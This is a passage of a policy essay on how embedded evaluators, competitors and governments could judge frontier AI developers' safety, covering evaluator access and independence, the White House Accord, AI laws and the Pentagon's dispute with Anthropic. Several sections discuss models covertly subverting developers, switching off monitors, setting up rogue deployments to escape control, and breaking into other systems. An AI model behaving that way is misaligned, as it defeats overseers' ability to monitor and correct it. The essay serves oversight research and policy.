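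| Developer | Evaluator | Size or length | What it may see | What it is to assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Access comparable to an employee's | Models' behaviour under attack, alignment and safeguards |
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's risk team | Risks from Anthropic's models |
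| OpenAI | Apollo | Six staff, four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice |
| OpenAI | METR | Two assessments planned | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Misaligned behaviour in that run, and later the monitoring itself |
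| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with selected alignment tests and safety documents | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Ongoing collaboration | Models' internal workings | Problems in training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees about its own terms, describing its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo had suggested in July that developers start with narrow slices of training data and widen access as trust and security improved. OpenAI has made roughly that kind of start, two months after Altman promised something larger.

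The short duration may be a bigger problem than the narrow scope, because a developer that knows when its assessors will leave could postpone a risky training run until then. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. The assessment would begin with the monitoring, security controls and permissions of internal agents, and with the alignment of models.

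Unlike the others, Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. A competitor shouldn't count Goodfire as another judge, even though it may well make OpenAI's models safer.

### From a safety claim to a published finding

An embedded evaluator could spend years looking around a frontier developer without reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a narrower task, in which the developer states its safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them. For scheming, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

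1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect reasoning about subversion.

Apollo is also assessing these claims at OpenAI. The design has a weakness, because a developer could choose to claim only what it can easily show, but using the same list everywhere reduces it.

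The third claim shows how an evaluator might reach a finding. Suppose Birch says that none of its models attempted subversion in 10 million internal sessions between January and June (the figures are invented). The evaluator first has to agree with Birch on what counts as an attempt. Switching off a monitor might count, but misunderstanding an instruction would not.

One confirmed attempt is enough to falsify the claim, so the evaluator starts with the most suspicious sessions, such as those in which a model could edit the monitoring software. If it finds no attempts there, it reads a random sample of 30,000 of the roughly 10 million remaining sessions. Suppose it finds none in the sample either. If more than one session in 10,000 contained an attempt, the chance of this result would be below 5 per cent, so the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that there were no more than about 1,000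 attempts in all.

That assumes its readers would recognise every attempt. To check, the evaluator mixes 100 staged attempts into the transcripts, and the readers catch 80. The sample is therefore as informative as 24,000 perfectly read sessions, and the upper limit rises to about 1,250 attempts. The third claim depends partly on the fourth, because the readers can count only the attempts they detect. Real attempts by a clever model might also be harder to spot than staged ones, which would raise the limit further.

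An honest evaluator would report that it found no attempts, that its evidence can't rule out up to about 1,250, and that this limit depends on how closely the staged attempts resembled real ones. Such a report would be useful, but it wouldn't verify a claim of "never". Apollo plans to publish two reports on OpenAI that describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess.

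In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR examined the argument and additional unpublished material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In May, METR (2026) published the original review together with an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

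METR reached this conclusion without having to show that the risk was high. This matters for Anthropic's own promises because the matching scenario in Appendix A depends on whether competitors can make strong arguments for their safety. If a judge applied the same standard to Anthropic, a finding like METR's would count against it even if its models were harmless.

### One evaluator, several companies

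METR had meanwhile tried assessing several developers together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents could set up "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, meaning copies of themselves running without the company's knowledge or permission. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing.

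METR combined this information with its own tests, public research and the results of an exercise in which someone spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a malicious model might escape control. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a podcast episode from a careers nonprofit, organises the findings by the motive, means and opportunity that a model would need. The broad conclusion across the four companies was that AI systems couldn't yet do real damage in this way.

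The report's design is its most useful feature for a judge. METR assessed companies rather than individual products, and planned to repeat the assessment periodically whether or not anyone was releasing a model. It could therefore examine how companies use models internally, which tests before a release often miss.

But METR wrote a separate private report for each company, and each company approved which of its unpublished information METR could disclose. A competitor reading the public version learns much more about the industry than about whether one participant is safer than another. The conclusion also applied only to the models of February and March. By July, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. METR hadn't examined that scenario, but the incident shows how quickly a reassuring finding can go out of date.

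### How independent the evaluators are

An evaluator is independent if nobody with a stake in the verdict can reward it for one finding or punish it for another. Independence is a matter of degree, and a judge can allow for some dependence when weighing the results. Suppose an independent evaluator would approve 90 per cent of trustworthy developers and 20 per cent of untrustworthy ones. A judge who was 50 per cent confident that a developer was trustworthy should become 82 per cent confident after the evaluator approves it.

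Suppose the evaluator needs the developer's goodwill, and so approves 99 per cent of trustworthy developers and 60 per cent of untrustworthy ones. If the judge starts at 50 per cent confidence, the evaluator's approval should raise that only to 62 per cent, but its disapproval should lower it to about 2 per cent. A dependent evaluator's criticism is therefore stronger evidence than its praise, while the reverse is true of a competitor. This makes METR's refusal to endorse Anthropic's argument in May valuable evidence, especially since Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months later instead of shutting it out.

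Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations. When it announced this arrangement, Anthropic said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies also do other business together. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In announcing an earlier partnership, Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and that the companies would sell services together. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe, they would be criticising a product that their colleagues recommend to clients.

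On the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't meet. Accenture is too large to depend on one client for survival, and it knows how businesses use AI, but its favourable findings would still deserve less weight than METR's.

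If developers paid evaluators from a shared fund, no single developer could cut off an evaluator whose findings it disliked, as long as it couldn't withdraw its share or choose who received the money. The evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole. Government funding would avoid that, but it would give evaluators a reason to please officials, who may have their own disputes with a developer.

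Anthropic says evaluators should understand how tests can go wrong and be independent of the company they assess. They shouldn't own shares in it or depend on it financially or operationally. Apollo Research removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated. Shares in a competitor can also bias an evaluator, since the competitor may benefit from an unfavourable finding.

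Donations can create a similar problem. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI in an unpaid pilot. The donors attached no conditions, neither company gave money itself, and there is no sign that the donations affect Transluce's work. But if Transluce published a damaging report, OpenAI could point out that nearly a third of the evaluator's income had come from employees of OpenAI's closest competitor.

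**Personal ties.** Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that evaluators and AI companies share funders and exchange staff. The head of one evaluation group used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. The Forum has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists gaps in it. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard is lenient about family and friends. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the assessed company but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. That last gap is serious for cooperative commitments because a competitor could then judge the developer through an evaluator it controls.

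Bak-Coleman calls the resulting evaluations clearly captured, which goes too far given what METR wrote about Anthropic in May. Much of the expertise needed to assess a frontier developer comes from working at one, so a ban on all former employees would leave evaluators easier to fool. It would preserve more of that expertise to require a waiting period before former staff can assess their old employer, or before evaluators can take a job with a company they assessed. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

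Evaluators can also have ties to each other. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Both groups are now assessing OpenAI, so if they reach the same conclusion, it should count as somewhat less than two independent opinions.

**Future access.** Even an evaluator with no financial or personal ties to a developer needs its permission to do further evaluations. Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January. Transluce hopes to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not finalised the terms, so it may be negotiating access for the second assessment while writing its report on the first. The Forum's letter asks developers not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and asks for funding that would continue after such conclusions. A developer could still decline to renew an agreement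 and give some other reason.

Transluce has one good protection, the right to report publicly what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. An evaluator that works for several developers is also harder to intimidate, because losing one wouldn't end its work. METR works for several, so it has this protection unless they all prefer a gentler evaluator.

### What a competitor would still need to know

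Embedded evaluators can settle some questions that competitors previously had to guess at. Anthropic expects them to verify that it is keeping its safety commitments, which could include confirming that a paused training run has stopped. That confirmation would be much stronger evidence than the developer's own announcement of a pause. Apollo's July paper lists other developers among those with no reason to trust a company's assessment of itself, and proposes that an outsider inspect the sensitive material and report only the conclusion.

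Evaluators assess one company at a time, mostly on questions agreed with that company, so Cedar can't ask METR whether Birch is safer than Alder. OpenAI's playbook requires comparisons of models to use the same tasks, scoring and budget, and comparisons of developers would need similar rules. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has much broader access at Anthropic. If each company had 10 serious faults, and METR's access let it find 80 per cent of them at one company and 30 per cent at the other, it would report 8 faults at the first and 3 at the second, making the more open company look worse.

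The published findings may also omit the models Anthropic would have to know about to apply Appendix A, which are the ones OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can't publish results about those models, although it can report the results to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

An evaluator can narrow the uncertainty about how safe a developer's models are, but other developers still have to decide how safe is safe enough. Suppose Alder reads that Birch's models made at most 1,250 attempts at subversion in 10 million sessions. Alder might accept that as grounds for matching Birch's safeguards but not for handing over its computers, and a more cautious developer might reject it as grounds for either.

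The evaluators at OpenAI are covering only half of what the assist clause requires. They are examining the company's models, tests and monitoring, which are evidence that it is safety-conscious. None of their assignments covers what its owners would do with AGI, or whether anyone could stop them. Someone with access to the company's agreements and board records could investigate the second question, but this would take lawyers as well as AI researchers.

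Competitors could solve part of this problem by writing the evaluator's task into the promise. Birch might commit to delay its next model by three months if METR verifies five listed claims about Alder, to an agreed level of confidence, before the end of June. The two companies would have to negotiate the claims and the threshold in advance, ideally before either knew which would be ahead, and their lawyers would have to consider whether the arrangement restrained trade. But if METR verified the claims, Birch couldn't avoid the delay by finding a new fault in Alder. Apollo made a narrower version of this point in July, when it wrote that developers who wanted to commit to limits on how they correct their models in training would need outsiders to verify their compliance.

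## When a government is the judge

A government could write the five claims in that example into law, and Alder and Birch would then not need an agreement with each other. Unlike a competitor or an independent evaluator, it could also apply them to Cedar, which never promised anything.

Governments can also force a developer to hand over evidence. METR sees what OpenAI has agreed to show it, but a regulator with the right powers could demand the monitoring records and punish the company for hiding them. A democratic government has a public mandate too, unlike OpenAI's directors, and voters can remove officials whose judgments they dislike.

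But governments have interests of their own. They buy AI for their armed forces, they want domestic companies to beat foreign ones, and their leaders have friends and enemies in the industry. A defence ministry that judges its own supplier faces something like the private cost *C* that makes a competitor reluctant to approve a rival. It would lose a useful product if it found the supplier unsafe, and it would lose some freedom of action if it accepted the supplier's limits.

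The US federal government used few of its powers over AI developers' safety in 2026. A June executive order created a 30-day window for national security agencies to examine the models most capable of hacking. Participation is voluntary, and the government can't approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In September the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports.

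### The White House Accord

He was speaking on 29 September, the day President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic and Brockman for OpenAI. The other four companies were Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any foreign developer.

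Each company committed to "four layers of controls and audits" in the accord, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length. The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) lists them.

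| Layer | What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure models don't break into other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
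| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes any faults | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

All of this is voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

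The audits' value as verdicts depends on who writes the standards. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the Accord lets the company decide what the controls are intended to do. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to "minimum internal standards" but doesn't name an outside body to set them. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, so they may settle on a shared minimum, but each could write its own.

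Suppose Alder's standard is to monitor 99 per cent of its AI agents' sessions and Birch's is to monitor half. If each meets its own standard, both pass their audits. A competitor might not even learn that they passed, because each company's auditors report to a committee of its board. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings or send them to the government.

The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, might eventually supply a common standard. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". The 120 days end around 12 February 2027, after the companies are due to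 have their own standards in place. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force also told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". However, the task force has no obvious penalty to impose under a voluntary accord.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The Accord's text supports Amodei's description. An outside auditor would be a real change for a company that has never had one, but the Accord doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding whether that company is safe enough.

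### What the law makes developers disclose

California, New York and the European Union have gone further by passing laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. From 2027 the office will publish annual reports on incidents but won't name the developers, so readers won't be able to use the reports to compare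 companies.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and issue a report each year.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. They must also keep technical documentation for the European Commission's AI Office, so officials can learn much more about the models than the public can. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is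 higher.

None of these laws produces a verdict on a developer as a whole. The Commission comes closest, since it could find that Birch broke the rules or that one of Birch's models was too dangerous to stay on the market. Such a finding would be good evidence that Birch wasn't safety-conscious, but the lack of one would be much weaker evidence that it was, because the Commission might not have looked. The laws also don't test whether a company is value-aligned.

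### The Pentagon's verdict on Anthropic

The best-known American government verdict on a frontier developer came from one of the developer's customers, the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. The department began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with the company in July 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited some uses, and in January 2026 the department asked for unrestricted use for "all lawful purposes".

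Anthropic refused to lift two restrictions, seeking assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government, citing national security, rejected any restrictions. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for either purpose, the radio station WFMD reported. In public, the two sides disagreed more about whether a supplier could restrict the military's use of its AI than about what the military should do with it.

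On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, formally determined that buying from Anthropic created a supply-chain risk, roughly a danger that someone could sabotage or manipulate technology the government depends on. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

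Officials argued that the military can't depend on a product whose maker keeps a say in how it is used. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, not a technology company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made a more practical version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He wrote that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will be available when the military needs it. This is a reasonable worry for a commander who has planned an operation around Claude. Trump gave a more partisan explanation, saying the United States would not let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights.

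Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's measures in late March. She ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and her order, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), describes the official record justifying the government's actions as "slim". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), summarises her ruling as a finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

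The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other case and was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the hearing in May two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were reason enough for the label.

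Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on 25 September, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to conclude that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a national security risk covered by the law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

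The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they apply different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", a term that poorly fits an American company in a contract dispute, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". But the second law still describes sabotage and manipulation, and critics think the majority read it too broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling when Congress's own words described different threats. The CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves other contractors unsure what could get them excluded.

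On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, and that he acted without giving the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The panel had accepted that Hegseth could act immediately on urgent national security grounds. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

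### The same refusal, judged twice

The Pentagon wanted to know whether Anthropic would support any lawful operation. A competitor deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's promises would want to know whether the company keeps to its stated limits when doing so is expensive. Anthropic's refusal helps answer both questions.

Suppose the competitor and the Pentagon both started out 50 per cent confident that Anthropic would hold to its limits under pressure. Suppose also that 80 per cent of companies that would hold to their limits would have refused the Pentagon's terms, as would 10 per cent of other companies, perhaps for publicity. After the refusal, both judges should be 89 per cent confident (0.40 / 0.45) that Anthropic will hold to its limits. Although they agree about the company's character, the competitor now has more reason to rely on Anthropic and the Pentagon has less, because they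 want different things from it.

A competitor should therefore learn very little about Anthropic from the designation itself. If the department would have labelled any supplier that refused its terms, anyone who already knows about the refusal learns nothing more from the label. The label does show how severely a company can be punished for refusing, which makes Anthropic's refusal a stronger signal if the company expected a punishment on this scale. The punishment could also make future signals weaker. If refusing becomes ruinous, even companies with firm principles will sign, and a judge will no longer be able to tell them from the rest.

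Many people outside the government took Anthropic's side. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 briefs supporting the company, from groups that included Catholic theologians, retired senior military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Thayer filed the only brief supporting the government. People who are angry about a decision are more likely to write to a court, so the count doesn't measure public opinion. But the briefs do show that some people with military experience, and some who work for Anthropic's competitors, judged the refusal differently from the department.

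The department could more easily have bought its AI elsewhere, which would not have required it to judge whether Anthropic could be trusted. Thayer himself accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Instead, the government punished Anthropic over a disagreement between buyer and seller by banning contractors from unrelated dealings with the company.

The case also affects how far developers can trust the task force behind the Accord. One of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, who became the Pentagon's research chief in 2025. If the task force ever judges whether the six companies have kept their commitments, it will include an official from a department that was fighting one of those companies in court when the company signed.

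### Verdicts across borders

A government that judges a foreign developer usually can't demand its records or send in inspectors, so it has to rely on evidence it can gather on its own. American officials can test many Chinese models because the developers publish the weights. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When the testers used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

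That is a large difference, and others can repeat the test. But the centre was evaluating models, and it couldn't see how DeepSeek protects its computers or how its managers respond to an alarm. The centre also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which concerns political values more than safety. The centre belongs to a department that promotes exports of American AI, so Chinese officials would have reason to discount its verdict.

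A Chinese government body would find it harder to test the leading American models, because their developers keep the weights secret. It could learn more about the companies, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published long accounts of their own accidents. A Chinese judge could use these accounts to build a detailed case against either company, while an American judge would have much less information about accidents at DeepSeek. Neither judge could fairly conclude from this difference that DeepSeek was safer.

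The two governments held talks on AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

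The talks therefore settled how the governments will contact each other, but very little about how either should judge a developer. The governments did not agree on a definition of a safe company or on a right to inspect one. The hotline could still help. If China reported an incident at one of its developers and American investigators later confirmed the details, American officials would have some reason to believe the next report. They could also check how often incidents became public that China had not reported over the hotline.

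Amodei's plan for China combines cooperation on safety with continued limits on chip exports. The two aims are compatible, but pursuing both makes it harder for China to accept an American judgment about safety. If the United States declared a Chinese developer unsafe and restricted its chips as a result, Chinese officials couldn't easily tell whether the motive was safety or competition.

### A public standard in place of private verdicts

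Amodei and OpenAI both want public bodies to help set the standard for everyone. OpenAI has proposed a role for governments' AI safety institutes, and Amodei's essay outlines a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their successors in an accelerating cycle), and measures to pace frontier development as a whole. Under such a law, no company would have to decide whether another was careful enough to stay in business.

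The argument is convincing for promises to match a competitor's safeguards. In the earlier example, the chance that all five rivals would give Anthropic strong evidence of their safety was 33 per cent. If a legal duty to satisfy a regulator raised each rival's chance of proving its case from 80 per cent to 98 per cent, the chance that all five would do so would rise to about 90 per cent. Cedar would have to open its records to the regulator but could keep its secrets from Anthropic. The companies would also be obeying a law instead of making a deal with one another, which would greatly reduce the antitrust risk.

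One objection is that the companies would write the standard in practice, since they know the most about the technology. Under the Accord they are already developing common standards among themselves, and the criticism of Anthropic's draft bill suggests that even a company known for caution may propose weak rules. Regulators could reduce this influence by hiring their own experts and publishing the companies' proposals, but they would compete for staff with some of the richest employers in the world.

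A government could also use the standard for other purposes, such as punishing a company over an unrelated dispute. Amodei is asking for more federal oversight from a government that blacklisted his company. That is consistent if the law sets clear criteria, because officials would then have less freedom to punish companies this way. The Pentagon case suggests that the body that judges developers shouldn't buy AI for the military, and that a company's willingness to accept military work shouldn't be among the criteria. Even with both precautions, the D.C. Circuit's ruling shows how much freedom judges may leave to officials who invoke national security.

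A minimum standard would also do little to help OpenAI apply its assist clause. If Birch passed, OpenAI would know that Birch was safe enough to operate legally, but not whether it deserved OpenAI's researchers and computers or what its owners would do after building AGI.

Governments do make broader judgments of companies in some industries. American bank examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5, partly on the quality of its management, and regulators can stop an unsuitable buyer from taking control of one. An AI regulator could similarly examine who controls Birch and who could remove them. But bank ratings are confidential, so other banks can't rely on them. OpenAI couldn't rely on the regulator's findings about Birch either, unless the regulator published them. The regulator would also have to decide which aims are acceptable in an owner, and an administration that considered a company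 "woke" could fail it for that.

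## How a verdict could be made transparent and open to challenge

An AI regulator would find it harder to fail a company for being "woke" if it had to publish its reasons and someone else could overturn its verdict. A verdict is transparent if outsiders can see the criteria, evidence and reasons behind it, and contestable if those it affects can argue against it to someone who can change it.

A verdict can be transparent without being open to challenge, and vice versa. Suppose Alder decides that Cedar is too careless to be worth waiting for, and publishes a 40-page explanation that wrongly claims Cedar doesn't monitor its AI agents. Everyone can see the mistake, but Alder has no duty to correct it, so the verdict stands. Now suppose Alder publishes nothing but lets Cedar appeal to a retired judge, who hears both companies in private and reverses the decision. Other developers can't tell whether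 Cedar won because its monitoring was good or because its lawyers were persuasive.

### Seven parts of a fair procedure

A procedure that provides both protections needs at least seven parts:

- Criteria published in advance. Otherwise the judge can look at the rival first and then choose a standard that it fails.
- A named judge. If nobody has the job, a company can avoid refusing a rival by never considering the question.
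- Declared conflicts of interest. Otherwise a director who would lose money by approving the rival can vote against it, and nobody will know to discount the vote.
- Written reasons. A rival that doesn't know why it failed can't fix the fault or show that the judge was wrong.
- A right of reply before the verdict. Without one, an error that the rival could have corrected in an afternoon may decide the case.
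- An appeal to someone else. Judges who review their own decisions seldom reverse them.
- A date for review. A rival that failed may improve, and one that passed may get new owners.

The assist clause has none of these in usable form, because OpenAI never defined the clause's two main criteria. Some of the same gaps have come up in court cases. The stock exchange in *Silver* gave its target no notice, reasons or chance to respond, and Anthropic makes a similar complaint about the Pentagon.

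The appeal needs careful design, because rivals will appeal only against refusals. Suppose 100 trustworthy and 100 untrustworthy rivals ask for help, and the judge approves 70 of the trustworthy ones and 10 of the untrustworthy ones. About 88 per cent of the approved rivals are then trustworthy. If the other 120 all appeal to a panel that decides 80 per cent of cases correctly, the panel will approve another 24 trustworthy rivals but also 18 untrustworthy ones, and the trustworthy share of approved rivals will fall to 77 per cent.

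The panel would do less harm if it could overturn a verdict only for a specific fault, such as a factual error or the use of an unpublished criterion. If 15 trustworthy rivals and 2 untrustworthy ones were approved on appeal under this rule, the trustworthy share of approved rivals would stay at 88 per cent. Someone else also needs the right to appeal against an approval, because the approved rival won't.

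### What existing rules already provide

OpenAI's embedded assessments have several of the seven parts. The protocols OpenAI published in November cover dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and publication.

Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, and then to executives and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive its unredacted findings. Transluce can therefore appeal to people outside the company's management. But the appeal process covers only the conditions of its work, and a competitor that disagreed with Transluce's conclusions couldn't use it.

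Under the new terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI had more control over some earlier reviews. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol. In an earlier case, METR (2025) removed a reference to confidential drafts at OpenAI's request, without changing its conclusions. A right to redact is safer than a right to approve, because readers can at least see that something is missing.

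Apollo's terms also restrict what it can publish from employees' statements. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the protocols call this attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company decide whether to confirm testimony against itself.

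The engineer might not get that far. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. That would deter someone who wanted to report a fault quietly. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

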